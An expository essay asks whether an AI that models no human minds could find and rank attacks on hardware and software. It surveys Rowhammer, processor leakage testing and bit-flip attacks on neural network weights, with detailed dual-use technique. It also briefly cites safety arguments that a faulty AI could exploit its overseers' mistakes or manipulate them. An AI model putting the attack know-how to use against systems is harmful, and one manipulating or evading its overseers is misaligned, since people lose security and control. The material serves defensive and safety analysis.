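# Can attacks on physical systems be found and ranked without knowing what attackers want?

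## The question and the four kinds of knowledge involved

Rowhammer is a fault in computer memory chips. A program that repeatedly reads one row of memory can flip bits in the rows beside it, changing a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, even though nothing has written to those rows. Yoongu Kim and colleagues brought the fault to public notice in 2014. Seaborn and Dullien (2015), in a post for Google's security research team Project Zero, reported flips on 15 of the 29 laptops they tested and described two working attacks built on them. *GPUThor* (2026) describes attacks on graphics-card memory that produce up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier ones.

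Measuring a chip can show which of its bits flip, but not which flips are dangerous. One of Seaborn and Dullien's attacks targeted page table entries, the 64-bit records in which a computer notes where in physical memory a program's data lies. If bit 51 of an entry changes from 0 to 1, the entry points beyond the end of the machine's memory and the attacker gains nothing. A flip in bit 12 is the same kind of physical event, but it makes the entry point to another page that does exist, which may be one the attacking program should never be able to write to.

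Memory makers knew about the fault before the public did, and the LPDDR4 memory standard already included countermeasures. Seaborn and Dullien suspect that the makers saw only a reliability problem. In a conference talk the same year, *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges*, Seaborn and Flake (2015) added that most people still saw it that way after Kim and colleagues had speculated about attacks, apparently because the flips are random and randomness seemed a poor basis for an attack. (Halvar Flake is Dullien's pseudonym.) So people could understand the physics of the fault and still misjudge how much it mattered.

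We can describe what they lacked by splitting security work into two bodies of knowledge: physical knowledge, which covers how to make a system misbehave, and knowledge of incentives, which covers why anyone would bother. People who accept this split claim that finding attacks takes only physical knowledge, so a machine that knew physics, mathematics and computing could do it without knowing anything about people. The objection is that the machine would produce an enormous list of possible malfunctions and could not distinguish bit 12 from bit 51, because the difference between them lies in what someone stands to gain. If the objection is right, finding attacks already requires knowledge of incentives, because nobody can work through such a long list unsorted.

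### Why anyone would want an AI that does not model people

The split matters to AI safety because some researchers would like to build capable AI systems that know as little as possible about human beings. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the case for this. The paper uses "human models" mainly to mean a system's learned models of human preferences and approval, such as one that predicts whether a person would approve of a described outcome. The term also covers models of other aspects of human thought and behaviour.

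Their first worry is about checking a system's work. Suppose an advanced system designs a transit network for a new city, and engineers review the design before anyone builds it. If the system has learned what people approve of, the design may look good because it is good, or because the system fitted it to the reviewers' taste. If the system knows about transit but nothing about the reviewers, a design that looks good is more likely to be good, because the reviewers' judgement is then an independent audit.

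Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. A programming error that reverses the sign of an objective does less harm when the objective concerns puzzles than when it concerns human welfare. A good psychological model of people would help a faulty system identify the mistakes its overseers make and the loopholes they overlook. A system that holds an accurate record of what people value also gives outsiders something to threaten. More speculatively, they suggest that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that a system built to predict goal-directed creatures might develop goal-directed parts of its own, though they think this last risk adds only a little danger.

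The argument about manipulation is the most relevant of these to security work. A system that could predict which employee fraudsters would telephone, and what they would say, would have most of what it needs to make the call itself. A list of dangerous bits in a page table entry doesn't help a system manipulate people. Anyone who obtains the list can still use it to attack computers, and a lack of knowledge about people does not prevent that.

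Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a proposal called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools (methods for inspecting the inside of a neural network) to make sure that it considers nothing outside that sandbox. Hubinger expects such a model to be much less able to trick people than one with a detailed understanding of human behaviour. But he does not think the sandbox guarantees safety, because with enough training the best-performing models would probably still acquire goals that set them against humans, and a model that considers only its sandbox might build another model that looks outside it.

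Hubinger grants that confining STEM AI to technical problems could severely limit its usefulness, though he thinks protein folding or nanotechnology might bring economic benefits large enough to compensate. His stronger objection is that STEM AI could not help make later AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about humans. It might therefore speed up technology, including the building of dangerous AI, without a matching gain in safety. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that before the system can start, somebody has to turn each useful job into a precise task that does not depend on humans, and they see no obvious way to do that in complicated domains. They add that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them, a point that remains in dispute.

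Defending computers and infrastructure would be a valuable addition to the short list of jobs for such a system. It looks like engineering, but unlike protein folding, it involves an opponent. The strictest version of the proposal would use a *mind-blind system*, which has no model of what people or other agents want, believe or will do. This rules out models of both attackers and the system's own users.

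### Finding attacks and ranking them

*Attack discovery* means finding a way to make a system do what its specification forbids. *Prioritisation* means ordering the discovered attacks by how much attention they deserve. The difference was easy to miss while discovery was slow, but discovery sped up in 2026. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to examine more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 candidate flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic's dashboard listed 1,726 of them as confirmed, and the projects had patched 97. Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human capacity to sort, report and repair what the model finds.

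These figures show that machines can do a great deal of discovery. They don't show that a machine with no knowledge of what attackers want could do the same, since Claude Mythos Preview is a language model trained on human writing and has presumably learned a good deal about what attackers look for. They do show how much now depends on ranking vulnerabilities, and the hard part is knowing which ones can be ignored. In MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, a report of a conference talk, Jay Gazlay of the US cybersecurity agency CISA concludes that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored."

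### What a locksmith needs to know

A step in finding or ranking attacks may need only an understanding of the machine, or it may also need a success test, asset values or an attacker model. A locksmith inspecting the locks in an office building encounters all four cases.

Someone with the maker's drawing of a lock can note every way in which the lock differs from it, such as a worn pin or a cylinder that turns a few degrees with no key in it. They don't need to know what the lock protects, or even that thieves exist. The drawing serves as a *specification*, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. "No further knowledge" therefore assumes that somebody has written a specification. Dullien argues in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) that nobody can define a software flaw without saying what the flawless program would have done.

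Most of the defects on the locksmith's list will not let anyone in, so he checks which ones let him open the door without the right key. This check is a *success test*, a formula or program that determines whether an attack has worked, whatever the attacker's motive. Dullien gives an exact one for a small server that stores secrets, each under a 32-bit password. A defender stores a secret under a random password, and an attacker exchanges messages with the server. The server is secure if no attacker has more than an *n*/2³² chance of getting the secret out within *n* replies, which is the chance that blind guessing would give.

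A test like this needs a *threat model*, a statement of which attacks a defence must withstand and which are excluded. Dullien's threat model lets the attacker flip a single bit of his choice in the server's memory, but doesn't state the attacker's goals. Dullien shows that one way of programming the server withstands this attack, while another, built to the same specification, does not.

Suppose two doors fail the locksmith's test, one to a stationery cupboard and the other to a cabinet of prescription drugs. The locksmith can't tell from the doors which failure matters more, but the owner can, because she knows her *assets*, the things whose theft, alteration or stoppage would cause her a loss. An *asset value* is a number or rank for how much the defender loses if a given asset is stolen, altered or stopped. The locksmith can rank the drug cabinet first from the owner's valuation alone,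 without asking who might want the drugs.

He might also know that the local burglars carry crowbars but no lockpicks, and that they sell laptops but have no buyer for drugs. This is an *attacker model*, an account of what particular adversaries want, know and are likely to do. With it, he could decide to check the window frames before the locks.

Security engineers have often worked without knowing what attackers want. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research describes the traditional threat model as a single defender, Alice, facing a single attacker, Mallory, who will try every attack he has until one works, so Alice has to block them all. The model leaves out the value of what she owns, the cost of attacking her, and how Mallory came to choose her. Herley objects that with two billion people online, there are far too few attackers for each person to have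 a Mallory. He also points out that if any gap in a defence is as bad as no defence at all, nobody can say whether software that records keystrokes is a bigger threat than a stranger looking over the user's shoulder.

For criminals who are after money, Herley argues that an attack is worth making only if E[G] − C > 0, where E[G] is the average gain over all attempts, including failures, and C is the cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into cash. The difficulty of finding worthwhile targets can make this condition hard to meet. Suppose that one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and that the criminal needs one success in 20 attempts to make a profit. He then has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among the rest. Many attacks that work in the laboratory don't meet Herley's condition. The condition doesn't cover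 spies and saboteurs, who may be the attackers who matter for a power grid.

### Four meanings of "it depends on the attacker's goals"

The challenge to the physical-versus-incentive split is based on the claim that an attack's importance depends on what the attacker wants. This claim means something different for each kind of knowledge.

Knowing what attackers want is not necessary when the task is only to list departures from a specification. The people who wrote a lock's specification may have had thieves in mind, but someone else can compare the lock with the drawing without thinking about thieves.

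For a success test, the claim is true but fairly harmless. An attack succeeds only relative to some goal, but that goal can be a condition on the machine's state, which a program can check. The choice between bit 12 and bit 51 is an example. The bits differ in whether the attacking program can end up writing to memory that is off limits under the specification, and a system can compute that without knowing what the program's owner would do next. People did choose this test from many possible ones because they had intruders in mind, but they can make that choice once and give the resulting test to the machine.

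Asset values measure the defender's loss rather than the attacker's gain, and the two can differ greatly. Herley cites black-market prices of $100 to $180 for access to a thousand compromised computers in rich countries, which is less than 20 cents each. Few owners would put their own loss that low. A ranking by asset value therefore shows where an attack would do the most harm, which may not be where one is likely.

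The claim holds in full only for an attacker model, because the ranking changes when attackers want something different, even if the machine and the stakes stay the same. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of bank customers who use their dog's name to protect an account. Learning the name will open an occasional account, but learning a million users' dogs' names costs far more than the accounts would yield, so a criminal who attacks en masse won't try. An estranged husband, however, already knows the name. Inspecting the bank's login page won't show which of the two will attack.

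The Rowhammer example shows that physical measurements need a success test to go with them, but it does not support the challenge's stronger claim that they need a theory of attackers. A case for that claim has to come from examples more like the dog's name.

In practice, defenders freely mix these kinds of knowledge. NIST, the US standards institute, used to aim to analyse every publicly reported flaw in its National Vulnerability Database, but stopped after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since 15 April 2026, it has routinely analysed only three groups of flaws (The Hacker News, 2026). The first is flaws that CISA lists as already exploited, a criterion based on what attackers have done. The second is flaws in software that the federal government uses, a criterion close to asset value. The third is flaws in "critical software", which an executive order defines largely by what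 the software has permission to do, so NIST can pick them out without consulting the attackers' record or the owner's losses.

A mind-blind system could at best take over the parts of such a ranking that need no attacker model. Which parts those are depends on the step, and a defender's work runs roughly in this order:

1. Find where a machine departs from its specification.
2. Choose what to worry about among the possible targets: which bit flip, which key or secret, which assumption behind the design.
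3. Rank the attacks, either by how far each would serve almost any goal or by asset values that people supply to a searching machine.
4. Allocate protection, usually without knowing what the attackers are after.
5. Check the ranking against what attackers went on to do.

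## Finding where a machine departs from its specification

*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) states the specification of computer memory as two rules: a read should not change the data at any address, and a write should change only the data at the address it is aimed at. Rowhammer breaks both rules. Because they are so simple, Rowhammer is a good first case for asking how much anyone has to know about attackers to find a fault.

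### How Rowhammer works and how Kim's team measured it

A computer's main memory (DRAM) stores each bit in a cell made of a tiny capacitor and a transistor that acts as its switch. The bit's value depends on whether the capacitor is charged. The cells are arranged in a grid, and those in the same row share a wire called the wordline. To read anything in a row, the memory controller raises the voltage on its wordline. This opens every switch in the row, and the charge flows into a buffer, which reads the values and puts the charge back. The controller then lowers the voltage to close the row.

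Capacitors this small leak. Under the DDR3 standard, which covers the chips Kim's team tested, a cell must hold its value for at least 64 milliseconds, so the controller refreshes every row within that time. Refreshing a row is electrically the same as opening it. But raising and lowering the voltage on one wordline makes some cells in nearby rows leak faster. If a program makes the controller open and close the same row often enough, a cell in a nearby row can lose enough charge before its next refresh to flip its bit. The team did not study the chips at the level of single devices, so they could only suggest mechanisms, such as electromagnetic coupling that briefly half-opens the switches in the neighbouring row. At least one major manufacturer confirmed these mechanisms as possible causes.

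For the main test, the team mounted 129 memory modules from three manufacturers on programmable circuit boards inside a heat chamber. They filled each module with stripes of zeros and ones, opened and closed every row about 2.3 million times at intervals of 55 nanoseconds, then read everything back and counted each cell that had changed as an error. Errors appeared in 110 of the 129 modules (85%), including every module made in 2012 or 2013. The most fragile of the modules they examined closely produced errors after only 139,000 openings of a row, and in the worst case one cell in 1,700 was susceptible.

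The team also caused flips on ordinary Intel and AMD machines with a short program that needed no special privileges. A control program that kept reading a single address caused none, because the memory controller opened the row once and then served every read from the buffer.

Nothing in those modules was worth stealing. The equipment only had to compare the stripes it wrote with the stripes it read, so this search needs no knowledge beyond the specification.

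A clean result is weaker evidence than an error, because it holds only for the access patterns that the testers tried. Manufacturers later built a defence into their DDR4 chips and claimed that the chips were free of Rowhammer. Mutlu (2023), one of Kim's co-authors, recounts in *Retrospective* how researchers refuted the claim in 2020 with a pattern that hammers many rows. Similarly, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *ρHammer* that the usual methods no longer worked on Intel's recent Raptor Lake processors, then reached the memory through a different type of instruction and got 2,291 flips a minute. The people who found these patterns were looking for attacks, but a broad enough search through access patterns could have found them without any knowledge of who might use them.

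### Fuzzing and memory errors

Software can go wrong in many more ways than a memory chip can, and people usually search for these faults by fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program a huge number of automatically generated inputs and watches for faulty behaviour. *Osiris* (Weber, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways of making the inputs. Some fuzzers alter valid inputs, for instance by flipping bits or splicing pieces together, and others build inputs from a description of the format the program accepts. Guided fuzzers also use what happened on one run to choose the next input.

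The simplest rule is to count any crash as a finding. Many errors don't cause a crash, so testers often add a memory-error detector. AddressSanitizer, a widely used one, inserts checks during compilation that stop the program when it reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, was an error of this sort. It let attackers make a server read past the end of a message and send back whatever was stored there.

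A detector checks memory use against a rule that applies to programs in general, so nobody has to write a specification for each program. The rule doesn't depend on what the program is for, so the detector treats a stray read that returns a private key the same as one that returns meaningless padding.

That is also why it misses so many flaws. A payroll program that sends everyone's salary to any employee who asks may never access memory outside its own. To catch this flaw, a tester would need a written statement of who may see which salaries, and the tester can't get that by watching the machine.

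### Testing processors against a written contract

Processors have a detailed specification, the instruction set architecture, which defines the result of each instruction but by design omits how the chip arrives at it. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the example of a program that multiplies an input by a secret number. Every correct processor returns the same product, but some take a shortcut when they multiply by zero, so anyone who times the program can learn something about the secret. Others always take the same time.

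Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack on processors, exploit side effects like these. When the instruction set was the only specification, a chip could follow it and still leak secrets, so someone had to write a stricter specification.

The result is a *leakage contract*, which lists what each instruction may reveal. Reineke's plain-language example allows every multiplication to leak its second number and every memory access to leak its address. A programmer who follows this contract keeps secrets out of both, and a chip designer must ensure that nothing else leaks. The multiplication program is unsafe under this contract even on a chip that multiplies in constant time, because the contract allows a later chip to add the shortcut.

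Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Revizor*, built a tool that tests commercial processors against such contracts. A processor complies if, for every program *P*, every pair of inputs *D* and *D′*, and every starting state *C* of the chip's internals,

Contract(*P*, *D*) = Contract(*P*, *D′*) ⟹ Attack(*P*, *D*, *C*) = Attack(*P*, *D′*, *C*).

Here Contract(*P*, *D*) is the record of everything an observer is allowed to learn while program *P* runs on input *D*. Attack(*P*, *D*, *C*) is what an observer can measure on the chip when the program starts from state *C*, such as which parts of the cache it used. (A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data.) If two inputs give the same contract record, they must also give the same measurements when the program starts from the same state. A violation is a program, a starting state and a pair of inputs that break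 this rule.

One example is a program that looks up entry *y* in a table only if *y* is less than 10. The lookup should never happen when *y* is 20 or 30, so a contract that exposes only the addresses of genuine lookups gives the same record for both. But many processors save time by predicting the outcome of a condition and working ahead. If the processor wrongly predicts that *y* is less than 10, it starts the lookup and then discards the result. The cache keeps a trace of entry 20 in one run and entry 30 in the other, so an observer can tell the runs apart. This is a simple case of the Spectre V1 attack.

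Revizor generates short random programs and runs each on the real chip with many inputs. It also runs them in an emulator that records what the contract allows to leak. It then picks out inputs with identical contract records and checks whether the chip's measurements for them differ. Because it compares chip measurements only with each other, it needs no model of the chip's insides, which manufacturers keep secret. Its designers used knowledge of processors, but not of attackers' goals, to steer it towards instruction patterns likely to make a processor guess.

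When the contract allowed no leaks from guessing, Revizor took just under five minutes on average to find a case of Spectre V1 on an Intel chip, and about 73 minutes to find a related vulnerability, Spectre V4. Oleksenko and colleagues then loosened the contract to permit these known leaks and found new variants of both, in which the time a division takes affects the cache. Another test showed that one Intel processor violates an assumption behind several proposed defences. The researchers say Revizor is fast because many different programs expose a leak of this kind, and the tool has to find only one of them.

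An extended version covers the boundaries between virtual machines, operating system and ordinary programs. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, ran it on six Intel and AMD processors and found four new leaks, with two false alarms. One of the leaks exposes cached memory from one virtual machine to another, which matters to cloud companies that rent the same hardware to several customers. For these tests the contract also has to state "which domains are considered adversarial" and which need protection. These labels are part of the threat model, but they only mark the two sides of a boundary and would be the same whether a hostile customer wanted passwords or medical records.

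### Searching for timing differences

The 2021 version of Revizor looks for unexpected leaks into a known channel, the cache nearest to the processor core. Osiris, which Weber and colleagues built, looks for new channels. It tests instructions in groups of three. The first is meant to put some part of the processor into a known state, the second may change that state, and Osiris times the third. It runs each sequence with and without the second instruction, and a large difference in time makes the combination a candidate. Osiris then repeats the measurement, tests the combinations in a different order, and checks that the first instruction actually resets something.

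Osiris's search is close to brute force. An older Intel processor with 3,377 usable instructions has about 38.5 billion combinations, and testing them takes nearly five days. Across five Intel and AMD processors, Osiris rediscovered two well-known side channels and found four new ones.

One of the new channels comes from the instruction that produces random numbers. Weber and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to steal a secret by detecting that another program has used this instruction. But two cooperating programs can use it to pass messages, and the team sent 95 bits a second this way between virtual machines on Amazon's cloud. Osiris had found only a difference in timing, and people had to work out how it could be used.

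Osiris's rule is only loosely a specification. It requires that the time an instruction takes not depend on what ran before it, and no modern processor meets this requirement, since caches exist to make repeated accesses faster. As a result, Osiris reported 68,597 side channels on one Intel laptop chip. Grouping them by instruction type reduced these to 186 groups, and a coarser grouping reduced them to 16. The grouping uses categories from the instruction list, so this step needs no knowledge of attackers either, but it doesn't show which of the 16 groups is dangerous.

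### Does the choice of specification bring the attacker back in?

None of these rules refers to what an attacker wants. One could object that they still reflect an attacker's goals, because somebody chose each rule by thinking about what could go wrong.

The reply is strong for leakage contracts. Researchers had been publishing timing attacks since 1996, and probably no one would write rules about traces in a cache without knowing that people read them. The choice of threat model also determines which violations can be found. With a patch for Spectre V4 installed and no conditional branches in the test programs, one of the Intel chips passed all four contracts that Oleksenko and colleagues tried in 2021. When they assumed an adversary who could also trigger certain internal routines of the processor, the same chip failed all four.

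Those tests differed, though, in what the adversary can do. The contracts don't list valuable secrets. Anything they do not expressly expose counts as secret, whether or not anyone would want it. So the choice of contract does reflect knowledge about attackers, but only about their abilities.

The reply is much weaker for memory. An accountant who isn't worried about attackers still needs her computer to keep figures as she entered them, so she would accept both of Kim's rules. Programmers likewise want to catch stray reads and writes because these make programs fail.

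A mind-blind system could work from any of these specifications once it had them. It could even do without part of the human choice by testing everything that one program can measure about another, and Osiris is a small step in that direction. This would produce a much longer list of findings, and a smaller share of them would matter. Knowledge of attackers mostly saves work at this stage. The payroll program is harder for such a system than the processor because the system doesn't know what the *owner* wants. People have to write that down, and they may leave something out.

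### The fault that looked like a reliability problem

The industry already knew about the deviation when Kim's paper appeared. Memory makers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that cells could disturb each other, and they screened their products for it. Intel filed several patent applications on "row hammer" in 2012. But Seaborn and Dullien had found no other public material that discussed security, and they suspected that vendors saw only a reliability problem.

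Kim and colleagues reached their own warning by reasoning about how a computer lays out its memory, which suggests that the vendors' problem was not the lack of an attacker model. They noted that the memory controller places the data of different programs in different rows, so a program that only reads its own memory can corrupt another program's data. They thought that with some engineering effort an attacker might even take control of the machine. The same reasoning would hold whatever the attacker wanted.

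People who wrote exploits for a living already knew that flipped bits could be useful. Seaborn and Dullien cite a 2003 paper by Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel that explains how a program can use random bit flips to break out of a Java virtual machine, the software layer meant to contain it. This knowledge does not seem to have affected how the memory industry publicly treated the fault.

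A reliability engineer wants to know how often flips will occur in normal use, and ordinary programs presumably have little reason to open one row 139,000 times between refreshes. A security engineer wants to know whether *any* program could cause flips. Asking this means supposing that somebody might write such a program on purpose, but it doesn't require knowing why. The missing pieces were therefore a worst-case question and an analysis of the consequences, and a system with no model of minds could have been given both.

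The history is too uncertain to settle the matter. Seaborn and Dullien also raise the possibility that vendors considered attacks but assumed they would be too difficult. If so, the vendors did have a view of what attackers could do, and it was wrong. Either way, Seaborn and Dullien advise hardware makers to analyse the security impact of "reliability" issues thoroughly, which is advice about consequences.

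Because of the delay, the vulnerable chips were already in people's computers by the time the danger was public. Mutlu recalls that almost all system vendors responded by refreshing memory more often, because this was the only practical remedy for chips already in use. Kim's team had judged that it would significantly reduce speed and increase energy use.

### More findings than people can check

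A person reviews the results of every search described here, which limits what the searches can usefully report. In the 2021 work on Revizor, Oleksenko and colleagues discarded any measurement that appeared only once, because someone has to investigate each reported violation by hand and one-off results are very hard to reproduce. They knew that this might throw away rare but real leaks.

AI systems have made the shortage of human time much worse. Google's Big Sleep and the systems entered in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, were already finding flaws in open-source software in 2025. Checking and repair can fall far behind. In the May 2026 figures for Claude Mythos Preview, only 7.5% of the candidate flaws counted as confirmed, and maintainers had patched fewer than 6% of those. Many of the unconfirmed candidates may still be waiting for someone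 to check them, so they are not necessarily false alarms.

Discarding findings that can't be reproduced and merging similar ones will shorten such a list without any knowledge of attackers. Neither step helps much with the flaws people have already confirmed, because a flaw can be reproducible and unlike any other on the list and still give an attacker nothing he didn't already have.

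## Choosing which bit flip matters

Graphics cards can now produce far more bit flips than anyone could investigate one at a time. *GPUThor* reports between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte of memory on four NVIDIA cards. Each flip breaks the rule that memory should change only when something writes to it, so a comparison with the specification flags them all without showing which are harmful. Which flips do damage depends on what the memory holds, and researchers have worked this out in some detail for page tables and neural network weights.

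### Where a changed page table entry points

The operating system divides memory into pages, usually of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes), and each page table entry records where one of a program's pages is stored. *PT-Guard*, by Saxena, Saileshwar and colleagues, describes the layout of a 64-bit entry on x86-64 processors, the kind in most PCs. Bits 12 to 51 hold the number of a physical page. The other bits hold permissions and settings, or do nothing.

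Suppose a machine has 4 GiB (2³² bytes) of memory in one unbroken range of addresses starting at zero. Each page has 2¹² bytes, so there are 2²⁰ pages, and numbering them takes 20 bits. In a page table entry, these are bits 12 to 31. If one of them flips, the entry points to a different page that exists. Bits 32 to 51 are always 0 on this machine, and a flip in any of them adds at least 2²⁰ to the page number, which takes it past the end of memory. So a flip in 20 of the 64 positions, or 31%, gives a different valid page.

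The 31% depends only on the layout of the entry, the page size and the amount of memory. On a machine with more memory, more of the positions are dangerous. Saxena and colleagues calculate that a terabyte of memory needs 28-bit page numbers, which would raise the share to 44%.

The changed entry may point to a valid page that is useless to the attacker, such as another page of the attacking program's own data. Seaborn and Dullien wanted the entry to point to one of the program's own page tables, because a program that can write to its page tables can give itself access to all of physical memory. Before trying to change an entry, their program filled most of memory with its own page tables, so that the changed entry would probably point to one.

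This preparation also made useful flips much more common. A page table takes up 4 KiB and covers 2 MiB of a program's memory, so page tables normally fill roughly 1/512 of the memory they describe. A flip in a random place would then hit one of the 20 useful positions about once in 1,600 tries. Once page tables fill most of memory, the odds are much closer to 31%. A machine that judged flips by their effect on an undisturbed computer would badly underestimate how often they are useful. It would need a description of what a hostile program can do before the flip, which belongs in the threat model and doesn't depend on the program's goal.

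Seaborn and Dullien's program sorted the flips automatically, based on the position of each bit. The same memory cells tend to flip repeatedly, so the program could test its own memory first, record which positions flipped, and skip any that were useless.

The count of 20 depends on how one defines success. Saxena and colleagues point out that flips outside the page number can be dangerous too. Bit 1 controls whether a program may write to the page, bit 2 whether ordinary programs may use it at all, and bit 63 whether the processor may run its contents as code. Bits 59 to 62 select a protection key, which separates parts of a single program from each other. If success means that a flip can make an entry allow access the operating system did not grant, these seven bits also count, and the total rises to 27 of 64, or 42%. The layout determines the count under either definition, but someone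 has to choose the definition first.

A defender may not have to choose among the bits. PT-Guard stores a 96-bit code in page-number bits that an ordinary PC leaves empty, 12 in each of eight neighbouring page-table entries. The code is computed from the entries with a secret key, so if any bit in them changes, the code no longer matches. In simulations this slowed the computer by 1.3%. Saxena and colleagues still had to choose which data to protect, and they chose page tables because the most severe Rowhammer attacks target them.

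### Why the other exploit could use 13% of flips

Seaborn and Dullien's other attack broke out of Native Client, a Google system that ran untrusted programs in a sandbox. Native Client checked a program's machine code before running it and accepted only instructions it classed as safe. A bit flip after the check could make safe code unsafe. The attack targeted a short instruction sequence that restricts where a program can jump. Part of the sequence specifies a register, one of the processor's small internal stores. If a flip changes which register is specified, the program may jump to an address the sandbox never restricted.

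The exploit's code could handle 13% of the possible flips in this sequence, and each of those changed the name of a register. Seaborn and Dullien say that with more work they could have used others, such as flips that turn one instruction into another. The 13% is therefore a minimum that partly reflects how much time they spent, whereas the 31% follows from the structure of the data.

A machine could probably find many of the remaining cases. Native Client already had a program that checked whether code was safe, so the machine could flip each bit of the sequence in turn, rerun the checker and keep every flip that made the code fail. Some of those flips might be impossible to exploit, but compiling the list would not require knowing what a program would do after it escaped. Attackers' wishes also had little to do with the choice of Native Client, which Seaborn says he picked first because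 he worked on it.

### When the number format decides

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine its output. It is less obvious what makes one flip in a weight worse than another, because no operating system rule separates permitted weights from forbidden ones. For weights in a floating-point format, the layout again largely determines which flips matter most. A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the scale, and ten for the mantissa, which holds the digits. The top bit of the exponent is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 usually multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A flip in the lowest bit of the mantissa changes the weight by about 0.1% at most.

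Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, tested this on real hardware in the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. They found only eight flips on an NVIDIA A6000 and tried four of them on five image-recognition networks. Two of the four hit the top exponent bit and cut average accuracy from 71% to below 0.1%. The other two hit the mantissa and changed average accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points. These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each network, each flipping a bit in a different weight. For one of the exponent flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the accuracy on average.

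Two of these flips changed the same position within a byte from 0 to 1, but one was ruinous and the other harmless. They differed only in whether the byte was the upper or lower half of a weight. Lin and colleagues also tried networks with 32-bit weights, but none of their flips hit a weight's top exponent bit, which limited the damage. A machine needs the number format and the starting position of each weight to sort flips like these.

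### Finding 13 bits among 93 million

Many networks in use store their weights as 8-bit integers to save memory and energy. These have no exponent. If the bits of a weight are *b*₇ to *b*₀, its value is

*w* = Δ(−128*b*₇ + 64*b*₆ + 32*b*₅ + … + *b*₀),

where Δ is a step size shared by all the weights in a layer. No single flip can change a weight by more than 128 steps, so the format offers much less help to an attacker. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

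They then looked for the worst flips with a method called progressive bit search. It uses a *loss*, a number *L* that grows as the network's outputs move away from a set of target outputs. In ordinary training the targets are usually labels that people have attached to the images. Here they are the undamaged network's own outputs, so the search needs no labels. It works in rounds:

1. The program runs a sample of images through the network and calculates the gradient ∂*L*/∂*b* for every bit *b*, which estimates how fast the loss would change if that bit changed. By the chain rule, the gradient for bit *i* is 2*ⁱ*Δ · ∂*L*/∂*w* (with a minus sign for the top bit). A bit therefore scores highly if it stands high in its weight and if the loss is sensitive to that weight.
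2. In each layer, the program takes the bit with the largest gradient, in either direction. It flips the bit if this should raise the loss, measures the actual loss, and restores the bit.
3. The program compares the measured losses, goes to the layer where the loss was highest, and flips that layer's bit for good. It then starts again with the damaged network.

The measurement in step 2 is needed because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and a bit flip is a larger change. The search is also greedy, meaning it takes the best single flip each time, regardless of later flips. An exhaustive search would be infeasible, since there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 13 bits from ResNet-18.

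Thirteen flips among 93 million bits reduced the network's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among the 1,000 image categories. ResNet-50, a larger network of the same design, needed 11 flips among 204 million. Rakin and colleagues suggest that an error in an early layer grows as later layers multiply it, though they say this explanation may be too simple for some networks.

This search needed a copy of the weights, a few hundred images and a formula for the loss. The formula is a very general test of whether an attack succeeded, because any departure from the network's normal behaviour counts as success. An engineer worried about bit flips from cosmic rays could use the same formula.

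Some of the 13 bits may be impossible to flip on a particular machine. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) therefore first scanned a computer's memory for cells that Rowhammer could flip, then searched only for weight bits that could be placed in those cells. Flipping between 2 and 24 bits lowered the accuracy of each of 12 types of network to the level of random guessing. They also found that flipping bits beyond the chosen ones reduced the damage, and that each network had many sets of flips that would work.

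So a bit may be critical only in combination with others, and a defender can't just guard the 13 worst bits. Rakin and colleagues tried training a network to withstand flips, but it had about 93 million bits, and the attack still worked by flipping others. A list of critical bits shows that a network is fragile more reliably than it shows which bits to protect.

### Changing the objective

One general test would be enough if the same bits were critical whatever the attacker wanted. Rakin, He and colleagues (2020), in *T-BFA*, kept the search almost unchanged but replaced the loss with three others. Each new loss measures how far the network is from making a particular mistake, so the search now tries to reduce the loss. The first loss is low when the network puts every image in a single category. The second is low when the network mistakes one category for another, whatever happens to the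 rest. The third is like the second but also increases with errors on all other images, so that the attack is harder to notice.

For the last two, they used pictures of hens and tried to make ResNet-18 classify them as geese. The network's accuracy before the attack was 69.2%.

| Objective | Average number of flips | Overall accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Classify every image as a goose | 32.6 | 0.2% |
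| Classify hens as geese | 16.7 | 32% |
| Classify hens as geese and leave other images alone | 27.3 | 59% |

All three attacks succeeded on nearly every image they targeted. Which bits are critical seems to depend on the objective. In the 2019 experiments, general damage to a network called VGG-16 took 15 flips, nine of them in the first six layers. Twenty flips confined to its first layer reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing among ten categories, while 20 flips in its last layer left it 85% accurate. In the 2020 experiments on two other networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, the last layer contained every bit chosen for the third, stealthy objective and over 90% of those chosen to put all images in one category. This is presumably because the last layer has separate weights for each category.

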